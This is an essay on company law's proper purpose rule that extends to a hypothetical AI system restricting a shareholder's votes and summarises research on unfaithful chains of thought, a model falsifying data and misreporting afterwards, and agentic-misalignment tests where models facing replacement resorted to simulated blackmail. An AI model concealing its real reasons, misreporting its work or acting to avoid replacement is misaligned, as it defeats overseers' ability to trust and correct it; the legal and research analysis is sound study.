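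The company said it had used the bond money mainly to repay debt, and the listing deadline was real. Tianrui alleged that the two rival cement producers had secretly agreed to take control, that the bondholders were connected with them, and that the directors had issued the shares to help the producers and to remove Tianrui's veto. The company asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial, so the judges had to assume these allegations were true.

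The company argued that Tianrui was the wrong claimant. Under the rule in *Foss v Harbottle*, only the company can normally sue for a wrong done to it, and a majority of shareholders can normally decide that it will not sue. Directors owe their duty to the company, so a shareholder who complains of a breach must usually bring a derivative action, suing on the company's behalf. In the Cayman Islands, the shareholder needs the court's permission to continue such an action if the defendant contests it. The trial judge, Mr Justice Segal, let Tianrui's claim proceed in 2020, but the Cayman Islands Court of Appeal struck it out in 2022.

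The Privy Council restored the claim. Courts had heard shareholders' challenges to improper share issues since *Fraser v Whalley* in 1864 but had rarely explained why the shareholders could sue. In *Howard Smith*, for example, nobody had disputed the point. Lord Hodge and Lord Briggs found the answer in the contract that the articles create:

1. The articles give the directors the power to allot shares as fiduciaries, so the contract contains an implied term that they will use it in accordance with their duties.
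2. The directors act as the company's agents when they allot shares. An improper allotment therefore puts the company in breach of its contract with the shareholder.
3. The shareholder suffers a loss of his own, because his shares carry less influence and may be worth less.

The term protects shareholders only from improper dilution by the directors. In principle, a shareholder can sue regardless of the size of their holding, whether it is 2% or 51%. The company may also have its own claim against the directors over the same breach.

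China Shanshui also relied on ratification, arguing that a shareholder could have no claim while a majority might still approve the allotment. The judges answered that, if this were right, *Hogg* would not have needed a trial, let alone an adjournment to see how the shareholders would vote. A court may pause a case to let shareholders decide, but the possibility that they will approve is no defence. China Shanshui's shareholders had in fact approved the new shares, but on the assumed facts the majority did so to oppress Tianrui, so their approval did not help the company either.

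The court said that ratification will sometimes defeat a shareholder's personal claim, even after a trial, and gave *Hogg* and *Bamford* as examples. Godfrey (2025), in *A shareholder's personal standing to challenge dilution of shareholding*, suggests that the court seemed to accept a general principle that a general meeting could not remove a fellow shareholder's personal claim by ratification, but the judgment does not support so broad a reading. It is less clear how a court should tell an ordinary majority from an oppressive one. South Square's *New Judgment*, a note from the chambers of China Shanshui's barristers, lists this among the questions for future cases, along with the scope of the implied term.

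### Is the rule a term of the contract?

Lord Sumption said in *Eclairs* that the proper purpose rule is not a term of the contract. The Privy Council said in *Tianrui* that the limit on directors' purposes is part of the corporate contract "as if it had been spelt out word for word in the articles". The two statements answer different questions, although they look contradictory.

Lord Sumption explained that directors are subject to the limit because equity imposes it. *Tianrui* accepts this and holds that the contract gives a shareholder the right to sue, even though the directors owe the duty to somebody else.

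A court can imply a term into a single agreement because the agreement would not work without it, or into every contract of a certain type because of the relationship the contract creates. The term in *Tianrui* is of the second kind, so a shareholder need not show that his own company's articles would fail without it. JKX's argument that any unstated limit had to pass a test of necessity would therefore fail under *Tianrui*, as it did in *Eclairs*.

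A party to a contract can't usually lose his rights because the others vote to excuse the breach, and Segal had concluded for this reason that the other shareholders could not ratify the allotment. Tianrui's lawyers, Lowe, Taylor and colleagues (2024), note in *The Privy Council confirms that shareholders have a personal claim* that Professor Wedderburn argued similarly in 1957 that a simple majority cannot excuse a breach of the articles, because that would amount to amending them. Oddly, a proper ratification still defeats the *Tianrui* term, and the term may be useless against an innocent buyer, so it has the weaknesses of an equitable claim as well as its content.

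King had avoided this difficulty in *Residues* by basing the shareholder's right on equity, with the contract only as support, which is closer to Lord Sumption's account. The Privy Council rejected this equitable basis because a shareholder neither gives the directors their power nor benefits from it as a beneficiary would, and so has no automatic right in equity to undo its misuse. The first point is debatable, since the shareholders together can change the articles that confer the power. But the contractual explanation at least identifies whose rights the company has broken, and it does not rely on the fiction that directors owe their duties to each shareholder.

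### The cases since *Tianrui*

Tianrui's lawyers expect the personal claim to extend to other powers that directors use to infringe shareholders' rights. The judgment gives them some support, because it treats *Eclairs*, where the board suspended votes, as a case of the same kind. But its formal statement of the implied term mentions only the power to allot shares.

Justice Tan had doubts about the term in the Matex case because shareholders had other remedies. English shareholders also have a strong remedy in sections 994 and 996 of the Companies Act 2006, which let them seek a wide range of orders for unfair prejudice, according to Mondaq's *The Privy Council upholds shareholders personal right to bring a claim*. The Cayman Islands have no such statutory remedy, so the personal claim matters more there. In *Jin Yao Holdings v Forever Winner*, a British Virgin Islands case, the court cited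 *Tianrui* as an example of a personal claim a shareholder could bring.

Ramsay-Hale (2025) considered a request for protection against further dilution in *Yi Zhang v Apex Prospect Limited*. Yi Zhang, the founder of a Cayman vaccine company, had owned 52.75% of it. He alleged that the directors had obtained an injunction on false grounds to stop him calling a meeting to remove them, then issued shares that cut his holding to 26.1%. He asked the court to make the company give him seven days' notice before issuing more shares or entering into unusual transactions worth over US$50,000.

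Chief Justice Ramsay-Hale treated the Privy Council's decision as the legal basis for Zhang's underlying claim. But an order against future conduct requires proof of a real risk that the defendant will commit a wrong, and she noted that an earlier infringement does not establish such a risk. This risk is hard for a diluted shareholder to prove, because under *Tianrui* a company may dilute him for proper reasons. Evidence that the company plans to issue more shares is therefore not enough, and he has to show that the next issue is likely to be improper too.

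A shareholder may also struggle to stop the first issue. Appleby's *The Exception To The Rule* (2026) describes one such case, *Han Vision v Raffles Interior*, also from the Cayman Islands. Han Vision owned 51% of Raffles and called for a meeting to remove the other directors. Those directors had fallen out with Han Vision's owner, Mr Zheng, after he signed an agreement for Raffles to buy a company for HK$300 million. His wife signed for the seller. Eleven days before the meeting, the board resolved to issue 200 million shares at an 80% discount. Han Vision's holding would fall to 42.5%, as Ms Reed's did. Han Vision obtained a temporary injunction the next day.

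Mr Justice Asif thought there was a serious question about the directors' purpose. He saw no strong evidence of an imminent cash crisis and accepted that the harm to Han Vision would be very hard to undo. These findings would normally favour keeping the injunction until trial. But if he kept it, Han Vision would probably replace the board, the new directors would abandon the share issue, and Raffles would never get a trial. He therefore required an "overwhelming" case, which Han Vision did not have, and lifted the injunction.

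The result is uncomfortable because the purpose rule exists partly to protect the shareholders' right to replace the board, yet the likelihood that they would use that right counted against an injunction. Han Vision could still ask for the share issue to be set aside after a trial, because an improper allotment is voidable. By then, though, a meeting with a different majority might have made decisions that were hard to reverse.

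### Outsiders who relied on the decision

The new shares may also be sold as time passes. Suppose Tarn's supplier sells his 200 shares to a pension fund, which pays a fair price and has no reason to suspect impropriety. *Tianrui* and *Residues* both indicate that a challenge may fail against someone who buys in good faith and without notice of the impropriety. If it did, Ms Reed would remain at 42.5%, even though the directors had breached their duty. The supplier could use the same defence if he had paid for the shares and known nothing of the board's plan, but it would be unlikely to succeed for the alleged conspirators in *Tianrui*.

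Section 40 of the Companies Act 2006 separately protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, by treating the directors' power to bind the company as free of any limitation under its constitution. An outsider need not check the articles, and the law presumes his good faith unless someone proves otherwise. Knowing that the directors are exceeding their powers does not by itself put him in bad faith. The section applies most clearly to excess of power, as when Tarn's directors borrow more than the articles allow and the lender relies on their authority.

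It is less clear that section 40 covers an abuse of power. On Lord Sumption's account, the limit on purpose comes from equity, so it may not be a limitation "under the company's constitution". If *Tianrui* has made the limit part of the articles, an outsider could argue that section 40 applies. That argument would be most useful to someone who knew what the directors were doing, since an innocent buyer already has a defence in equity. A court would probably be reluctant to let a rule designed to protect shareholders help someone who had knowingly taken part in diluting them, and might well find that he had not acted in good faith.

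### What the directors may have to pay

Directors may still be liable after their decision is set aside. Section 178 of the Companies Act 2006 preserves the older civil remedies for breach of their duties, so a company can seek an injunction, compensation for its loss, or any profit a director made from the breach. The company must prove loss to claim compensation, though not to set the transaction aside, so compensation for an improper share issue may be small. Tarn, for example, received the supplier's money, and the main loss fell on Ms Reed, to whom the directors did not owe the duty. A board that signs away the bakery's management at a high price to frustrate a vote could owe much more.

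Under section 1157 a court may excuse a director from some or all personal liability if he acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused. Directors like Cramphorn's, who sought nothing for themselves, might ask for this relief. Honesty alone would not be enough, and the court would also consider whether they had taken advice and whether they could have consulted the shareholders first. Even if the court excused them from paying, it could still set aside the share issue.

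## Whose purpose counts when an AI system decides

The directors of Millers and JKX had to explain in court why they had acted. If a company lets an AI system restrict a shareholder's votes, it is less clear whose explanation a judge should ask for. No court appears to have applied the proper purpose rule to an AI system's decision. The closest authorities concern contracts, taxes and consumer protection, and they give different answers.

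Suppose Tarn, the bakery company, is now a public company with an article like JKX's article 42, which lets the board restrict the shares of anyone who answers a disclosure notice falsely. The directors sincerely want to know who has an interest in Tarn's shares. They set up an AI system that sends the notices, checks the replies and identifies shares to restrict. The same system helps organise the annual meeting, and its instructions for that task include getting the board's resolutions passed.

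Before the meeting, the system selects Ms Reed's shares. Her reply contained an error, but several other shareholders who made the same error are passed over. The system selects her shares because her votes would defeat a resolution. None of the directors foresaw this.

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper, points out that AI models do not understand their tasks in the way people do, so it may be wrong to say that the system had a purpose. For this example, it is enough that the choice depended on the vote, and that the system would have left Ms Reed's shares alone if the resolution had been safe. Proving this would be a separate difficulty, so in this example nobody disputes it.

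### Directors and delegates must be persons

Tarn cannot solve the problem by making the system a director. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director (a "natural person"). Other directors can be companies, but section 250 still refers to a "person" occupying the position of director. An AI system is not a human being and, as the Law Commission notes, has no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Even a system that made every decision for a board would not owe a director's duties.

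Delegation raises the same difficulty. Under article 5 of the model articles, the standard constitution for companies that do not write their own, directors may delegate their powers to any "person or committee" they think fit, by any means they choose. An AI system could be the means of delegation, but it is not a person to whom the directors could delegate. If Tarn's board resolved to "delegate" its power over shares to the system, a court would have to describe the arrangement differently. It might say that the directors were exercising the power themselves, with the system as their instrument, that they had delegated it to the employee who ran the system, or that nobody had validly exercised it.

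Tarn could adopt a special article allowing automated restrictions. This would help show that a restriction was within the scope of the power, but the system still could not owe a fiduciary duty.

Section 173 separately requires each director to exercise independent judgment, although directors may act in a way that the company's constitution authorises. They can therefore take advice, and can delegate where the articles allow it, but they cannot just do as someone else says. The Law Commission raises a similar concern about public authorities, which must not fetter their own discretion but may do so if their officials habitually follow an AI system's output. Its paper leaves open how much reliance is too much and does not discuss directors' duties.

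### When directors act on advice

The law is clearest when the system only makes recommendations. The directors exercise the power themselves, and a court examines their purposes, as it did in the JKX case. Suppose the system recommends restricting Ms Reed's shares and gives her false reply as the only reason. The directors check the reply, find the error and restrict her shares to make her correct it. Their purpose is proper, even though the system would not have flagged her if her votes had not been a threat.

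If a chairman had steered the board like this, Ms Reed could rely on section 172, but an AI system owes the company no loyalty. Public law might help someone in her position more. The Law Commission warns that an error in an AI system's output could affect an official's decision and make it unlawful. The purpose rule has no clear equivalent, because it concerns what the directors were trying to achieve, not whether they had good information.

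If the recommendation mentions that the restriction would win the vote, the directors may still have a proper purpose, but they would have to explain why they restricted Ms Reed's shares and nobody else's.

### When directors approve without reading

Over time, Tarn's directors may stop checking. The Law Commission describes two reasons people rely too much on automated systems: they monitor a system less as it improves (automation complacency), and they may trust it over other sources of information (automation bias). Suppose the board now approves a list of restrictions every Friday without opening the files, and one week Ms Reed is on the list.

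The directors are still the people using the power, but it is hard to say why they used it against her. They might say they approve the lists to enforce disclosure. If the court accepts this, it will find a proper purpose. If the directors had no purpose concerning Ms Reed, she could argue that they breached section 171(b), which requires them to use the power for its proper purpose.

She might do better to attack the decision on other grounds. The directors probably failed to exercise independent judgment. The restriction would also be an excess of power, whatever its purpose, unless they knew or had reasonable cause to believe that her reply was false. That may be difficult to show if none of them had seen it.

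*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, raises the more basic question of whether someone has made a decision if they have not considered the matter. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to waive the interest. An official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, inclusive of interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the full amount with a bank loan he had obtained on the basis of the letter, but the tax office later refused to waive most of the interest.

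All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two of them held that the tax office had not decided to waive the interest, because no official had reached a conclusion on the request. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) describes the missing element as a mental process. Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports that an attempt to take the case to the High Court failed.

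Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, he thought, an authority could disown a decision by saying that its official had meant something else. He added that the expectation that a human mental process lies behind every decision might soon be "an artefact of the past". *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also argues for interpreting "decision" more flexibly.

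The majority's reasoning could help Ms Reed. If nobody reached a conclusion about her shares, the board never restricted them and her votes count. She would win without showing an improper purpose, because the board would have made no decision. But the argument is doubtful for the Friday lists, because Tarn's directors meant to approve whatever was on them, whereas the tax official had meant to postpone the question of interest. The argument is stronger if the system restricts the shares without any human involvement, but then it goes too far, because a company could use it to disown any automated act it regretted.

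Kerr's approach avoids that result. The notice restricting Ms Reed's shares would be a decision because it looks like one and comes from a system that Tarn uses to make such decisions. But Kerr does not require a mental process, which is what the purpose rule examines. A court that followed him would have a decision to review but would still need to find the purpose behind it.

### When the system acts alone

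The board might instead give the system standing authority to restrict shares. The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) contains the fullest judicial discussion of whose mind counts when software acts alone. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded there using a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost entirely himself. He had set a default selling price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the later market rate, in case the program had too few orders to calculate a price.

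In April 2017 a fault at the Quoine exchange left it with very few orders. Quoine's software flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was the one Boonen had set for B2C2. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the customers had been mistaken about the price, and that B2C2 had known this or ought to have known it. But the programs had made the contracts without human involvement, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It held by four to one that the programmer's knowledge counted, because B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do. The majority therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or ought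 to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, so the majority upheld the contracts.

The majority also considered what happened after Boonen wrote the program. If the programmer, or the person running the program, learns of a mistake before the contract is made and lets the program continue in order to profit from it, that knowledge counts too.

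This reasoning does not fit Tarn well. The court stressed that B2C2's program could not develop its own responses to varying conditions, but Tarn's system found a way of winning the vote that nobody had programmed. The trial judge had said that the law would probably develop, particularly for a computer with "a mind of its own". Tarn's system may also have no single programmer. One company may have trained the underlying model, and another may have adapted it before Tarn's staff wrote the instructions. The Law Commission describes such supply chains. The people who trained the model have never heard of Ms Reed, and in the example nobody at Tarn meant to win the vote by restricting her shares. A court that looks only at the programmers' minds will find no improper purpose.

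Lord Mance, who had also sat in *Eclairs*, dissented in *Quoine*. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought of the trades, knowing the circumstances in which the computers made them. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown".

A similar test would help Ms Reed, because a reasonable director who knew why the system had chosen her shares would see that the reason had nothing to do with disclosure. But Lord Mance supported his test by pointing out that courts applying contract law generally judge people by what they must reasonably be taken to have understood. Under the purpose rule, courts look at what directors actually had in mind, so his test would change that rule more than it changes contract law.

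### Reading the purpose from the company's system

A court could also infer the purpose from the company's systems, policies and practices, without attributing it to a particular person. The Australian law professor Elise Bant favours this approach, which she calls "systems intentionality". Lawyers have traditionally linked a company's state of mind to that of its board or other individuals, as the University of Western Australia's *Catching corporate fraud* explains.

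The High Court of Australia gave this approach some support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a consumer law case. A college had removed two safeguards that reduced the risk of unsuitable or unwitting students taking on large debts for no benefit. Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability* reports that the court unanimously held that this was unconscionable and that the chief executive was liable as an accessory. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct* notes that the court did so without evidence that the decision-makers had wanted the students to suffer.

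Bant (2024), in *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, says the High Court found that companies think and act directly through their systems. In the version republished by YourLifeChoices, she adds that the decision has implications for corporate wrongdoing through AI. Her account may overstate what the court as a whole decided. In an email to other lawyers, Bant (2024), in *HCA on unconscionable conduct and accessory liability*, attributed the extended discussion of corporate intention to two of the seven judges, Justices Gordon and Edelman, who wrote separately. The legal scholar Cheong says that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones supported the relevant part of Gordon's reasoning. That would mean four judges supported the general approach, if Edelman's version is close enough to Gordon's.

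On this approach, a court could find an improper purpose at Tarn even though no human had one. Tarn uses the same system to enforce disclosure and to get the board's resolutions passed, and nothing stops the goal of passing resolutions from influencing enforcement. If the system regularly restricts shareholders who threaten a resolution and spares others who make the same disclosure errors, a court could infer that Tarn uses the restrictions to win votes. A single case would be weaker evidence because it might be a malfunction.

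This approach is harder to fit into section 171. The directors' duty protects the company, so a finding that the company had an improper purpose attributes the fault to the party the duty protects. A shareholder's personal claim under *Tianrui* does not avoid the problem, because it still requires that the directors breached their duty. Cheong also says that English company law has no stable framework for faults spread across an organisation, because it focuses on which individuals' acts or knowledge count as the company's.

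### The purpose of the directors who deployed the system

An English court would probably start with the purpose of the directors who set up the system, since they hold the power and owe the duty. In the example, they wanted information, which is a proper purpose for restricting shares. A court that considers only this purpose will find nothing wrong, even though the system took away Ms Reed's votes for a reason that would have been improper if the directors had acted on it.

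The Law Commission describes a similar gap in criminal law. Suppose an AI system that handles a company's communications with investors learns that false statements are more likely to persuade them to invest, and nobody checks its messages before they go out. It is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but a company generally has the necessary state of mind only if a court can attribute the state of mind of a human being to it. If nobody knew about the false statements or unreasonably took a known risk of them, there may be no offence. The Law Commission does not say the law must fill every such gap, because people and companies also cause harm for which nobody is liable.

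At Tarn, the gap narrows once the directors find out what the system has done. If they learn before the meeting why it chose Ms Reed, and leave the restriction in place so that the resolution will pass, they have an improper purpose of their own. They therefore have a reason not to ask why it chose her. The court in *Quoine* said that deliberately ignoring the obvious can count as knowledge, but directors can know that a system may misuse a power without intending it to.

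The possible answers also differ if the company secretary wrote the system's instructions in order to win the vote and hid this from the board:

| Where the court looks for a purpose | Nobody intended the result | The secretary secretly intended it | The directors found out and kept the restriction to win the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| The programmer or the person running the system | No improper purpose | Improper | Improper, if the directors count as running the system |
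| A human being who reached a conclusion | No decision, so no purpose | Probably no decision by anyone with authority | Improper |
| The company's system | Improper, if there is a clear pattern | Improper | Improper |
| The directors who deployed the system | No improper purpose | No improper purpose | Improper from the time they decided to keep it |

### Separating the decision from the blame

Suppose Tarn's board had properly delegated the power to a human manager, who then restricted Ms Reed's shares to win the vote. A court would probably examine the manager's purpose, because he used the power. It would be unlikely to uphold the restriction merely because the directors had meant well when they appointed him. If the law ignored the equivalent reason for a computer's choice, a board could avoid the purpose rule by automating its decisions.

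Parliament could give AI systems legal personality, so that a system could take the manager's place as a delegate. The Law Commission calls this a potentially radical option and is not convinced that any current system is advanced enough to justify it. It also notes the objection that developers could use such systems to shield themselves from liability.

A court could instead decide whether the restriction is valid separately from whether the directors are liable. It could take the system's reason for choosing Ms Reed's shares as the purpose for which Tarn used the power, and set the restriction aside on that basis. It would still judge the directors by their own purposes and by how carefully they had set up the system.

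Lord Sumption's statement that a court may consider only the purposes in the directors' minds is an obstacle to this approach. But he was excluding good reasons that a board could have had but did not, and he was not considering software that chose whose votes to restrict. Section 171 is a more serious obstacle because it concerns only what a director must do. Even if a court overcame both obstacles, Ms Reed would need to show why the system had chosen her shares.

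## Finding an AI system's purpose from its reasons and from repeated runs

Even if a court accepts that the reason Tarn's AI system restricted Ms Reed's shares can count as the purpose of the restriction, she still has to prove what that reason was. Tarn says the system acted on the error in her reply to the disclosure notice, which would be a proper ground. She says it acted because her votes would have defeated a resolution.

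For this purpose test, we can define a system's purposes as the considerations that change its decisions. Winning the vote was one of its purposes if the system would have been less likely to restrict her shares had no vote been at stake. This definition doesn't require anyone to decide whether the system wants anything. As with a board's purposes under the but-for test, a tester has to remove all the improper considerations together.

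Ms Reed can look for evidence in what the system wrote when it made the decision and in what it does when someone reruns the decision without the vote.

### What the system wrote

If Tarn kept the chain of thought that the system wrote before it acted, this record has one advantage over a director's evidence in court, because it dates from before anyone had sued. The email in which JKX's chairman described efforts to "carry the day" has the same advantage. But the chain of thought helps only if it is what researchers call faithful, meaning that it mentions the considerations that affected the decision.

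In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested the faithfulness of models' chains of thought by planting hints. A model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint favouring one option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the method and repeats it.

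Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions, adding six kinds of hint that all pointed to wrong answers. One kind was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer, and another was a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

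Young's results differ from Anthropic's partly because the researchers measured differently. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a disclosure rate of 74.8%, against Anthropic's 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgment broader, and that the model may have changed between the studies. Scoring the same answers another way raised his overall average to 82.6%. A court therefore couldn't take a disclosure rate from a published study and apply it to Tarn's system.

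The models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. They may be readier to mention an influence that looks like rule-breaking. That is unlikely to help Ms Reed, because Tarn had instructed its system to get the resolutions passed, and nothing marked the vote as a forbidden consideration.

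Using a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A board's emails can likewise reveal more than its formal minutes. If Tarn kept only the notices its system sent to shareholders, it would lose the better evidence.

A newer model's chain of thought can reveal less than an older one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading what they write.

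In some of the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI changed one thing in a task, such as by adding a hint, and asked a second model to judge from Astra's chain of thought whether the change had influenced the answer. In two tests, one about health questions and one about destructive actions, the change shifted Astra's answers but the chain of thought contained an "independent-looking rationale". Most of the overall decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. In the health test, however, Astra's final answers mentioned the change more often than the older model's did, so Tarn would be wise to keep both the chains of thought and the final answers.

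### The parallel with directors' testimony

In *Howard Smith*, the company's need for capital was real but did not explain the share issue. Similarly, a model may give a sound reason for its answer that seems independent of the hint but does not explain why the answer changed when the hint appeared.

Directors who are being sued have a motive to give what Lord Sumption called "artificial and defensive" accounts. A model can produce a misleading account without any such motive, because its training may have favoured tidy explanations. In one test, Astra used euphemistic wording, which OpenAI says is not necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. Ms Reed only needs to show that the account is incomplete, so she does not have to prove concealment.

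She would also find it harder to cross-examine the system. Her barrister could ask it why it chose her shares, but it would generate a new answer from whatever records it had rather than remember its reasons. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model sometimes falsified data in a simulated research task. When questioned afterwards, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld corrections.

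*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling a chain of thought unfaithful just because it omits a hint. The chain may pass other tests, such as whether the answer changes when researchers replace the reasoning with meaningless filler. This is a fair point about what "faithful" means, but it would not help Tarn much. The system's reasoning about Ms Reed's error might have led to the restriction, and her votes might still have been why it examined her reply so closely.

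### Repeating the decision

To repeat the system's decision without the vote, a tester should:

1. Recover everything that went into the original decision: the version of the model, its instructions, Ms Reed's reply, the other files it read and the settings that control how much its output varies.
2. Make a second copy that differs only in the improper consideration.
3. Run both copies many times, cut off from the real share register.
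4. Compare how often each copy restricts her shares.

Each run without the improper consideration is a counterfactual run. The runs need to be repeated because most language models can give different answers to the same input. For a deterministic program like B2C2's in the *Quoine* case, one run of each copy would be enough.

Researchers already use this approach to find considerations that models leave out of their chains of thought. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies it to hiring, loan and university admission decisions, including 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The method compares decisions on pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, and tests statistically whether changing that factor shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain. It then excludes factors that the model mentions too often to count as hidden. If a shareholder suspected something improper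 but did not know what it was, they could use a similar search to find considerations to test.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester runs each copy 100 times. The system restricts Ms Reed's shares in 92 runs with the vote at stake and in 31 runs without it. The vote clearly affects the system's decisions, but her case concerns one restriction, and the system sometimes restricts her shares without the vote. She needs to know how likely it is that this restriction depended on the vote.

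In *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), the computer scientists Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an event would not have happened without a cause, given that both occurred. The tester cannot measure it exactly, because nobody can observe the same run both with and without the vote, but the two restriction rates set limits on it.

In 100 hypothetical decisions about Ms Reed with the vote at stake, the system restricts her shares in 92. Without the vote, it would restrict them in 31 of the same 100. If all 31 are among the 92, the vote made the difference in the other 61, or 66% of the 92. At most eight of the 31 can fall outside the 92, which leaves an overlap of 23. In that case, the vote made the difference in 69 decisions, or 75% of the 92. The probability of necessity is therefore between about 66% and 75%.

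In general, if *p* is the restriction rate with the consideration and *q* is the rate without it, the limits are:

- lower limit: (*p* − *q*) ÷ *p*, or zero if *q* is larger than *p*;
- upper limit: the smaller of *p* and 1 − *q*, divided by *p*.

The table applies the formula to three possible results.

| Restrictions with the vote at stake | Restrictions without it | Probability that the restriction depended on the vote | Probability that it would have happened anyway |
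|---|---|---|---|
| 92 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 66% to 75% | 25% to 34% |
| 92 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 46% to 54% | 46% to 54% |
| 92 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 4% to 13% | 87% to 96% |

These limits depend on an assumption that Tian and Pearl call exogeneity, which means that the way the system would respond to either copy must not depend on which copy it actually receives. The tester can satisfy this by deciding which copy goes into each run. The original decision must also have come from the same process as the test runs, with the same model and information.

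The range becomes a single figure if we also assume that adding the vote never stops the system from restricting a shareholder it would otherwise have restricted. Under this assumption, called monotonicity, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit, which is 66% in the first case. But a system might occasionally decide against a restriction because imposing it just before a contested vote would look bad, so Tarn's tester should probably not assume monotonicity without evidence.

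The calculation also treats the observed rates as the true ones, although 100 runs can only estimate them. The conclusion in the first case is fairly secure, because the lower limit would still be about 52% even if the true rates were 85% and 41%, near the unfavourable ends of the usual 95% margins of error. In the last case, a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance. A thousand runs of each copy would probably settle whether the vote had any effect.

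The result also depends on whose file the tester uses. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over the death of a Mr A, who had chosen to take a drug. In an experiment that assigned patients to take the drug or go without it, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 died without it. Those figures alone suggest that the drug accounted for only one in eight deaths among the people who took it. But they also invent figures for patients who made their own choice, among whom the terminally ill had avoided the drug. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every patient who chose the drug and died would have survived without it. An average can therefore be badly misleading about one person. Tarn could not answer Ms Reed by showing that votes make little difference on average across its shareholders, since most of them hold too few shares to threaten a resolution.

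### "Probably" or "inevitably"

In *Eclairs*, Lord Mance asked whether the same decision had to be inevitable or only probable. Repeated runs make it possible to put that question in numbers.

With 92 and 31 restrictions, Tarn loses whether it has to show that the restriction would probably have happened anyway or that it was inevitable. With 92 and 88, it wins on the first standard and loses on the second. With 92 and 50, the range includes 50%, so the runs do not show whether the restriction would probably have happened anyway, and whoever has the burden of proof loses. Tarn could narrowly win that case on the first standard by proving monotonicity, which would put the chance of the same decision at 54%.

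Using figures like these has some precedent. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. If the vote more than doubles the restriction rate, the probability of necessity must be over half. In the first case, the vote almost triples the rate.

Inevitability is much harder to show. Even if the system restricted Ms Reed's shares in all 100 runs without the vote, it might still leave them unrestricted about 3% of the time in the long run. Mr Justice Mann called the JKX board's decision "virtually inevitable" from his impression of the witnesses, and he did not have to give a percentage. A judge with test results would have to decide whether 97% was close enough. If not, a company could hardly ever defend a system whose output varies at all.

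### A threat of replacement

Researchers have used comparisons of this kind to study why AI systems act against the organisations that use them. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on what it called agentic misalignment. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes how the researchers placed a model in a fictional scenario with access to a company's emails. When the model faced replacement or a conflict with the goal it had been given earlier, it often acted against the company to defend that goal, sometimes through simulated blackmail.

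Because the researchers wrote the scenario, they could compare the model's behaviour with and without a goal conflict, and with and without a threat of replacement. If blackmail is more common with the threat, the threat is one of the considerations that change the model's decisions, whatever reasons the model writes down. A model that uses blackmail to avoid replacement would resemble the directors in *Fraser v Whalley*, who used the company's powers to avoid being removed.

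The written reasons can be misleading here too. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied a blackmail scenario by removing individual sentences from a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue from that point. Models sometimes wrote that their survival took precedence over other ethical considerations. Removing these statements had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, and they were easier to eliminate than any other type of sentence. The decision seemed to depend more on the model recognising that it had leverage and forming a plan.

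This does not show that the threat itself was irrelevant, because deleting a sentence about survival leaves the threat in the emails, where it can still affect the decision. For Ms Reed, the result means that a line such as "her votes would defeat the resolution" is not conclusive evidence of the system's purpose. The system may have noted the fact without acting on it, much as a director can welcome an effect of a decision without making the decision for that reason.

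### What to remove

A tester has to choose how to remove the vote as a factor in the decision. Deleting the instruction to get the resolutions passed comes closest to removing a purpose without changing the facts, but the system might still infer from other documents what the board wants.

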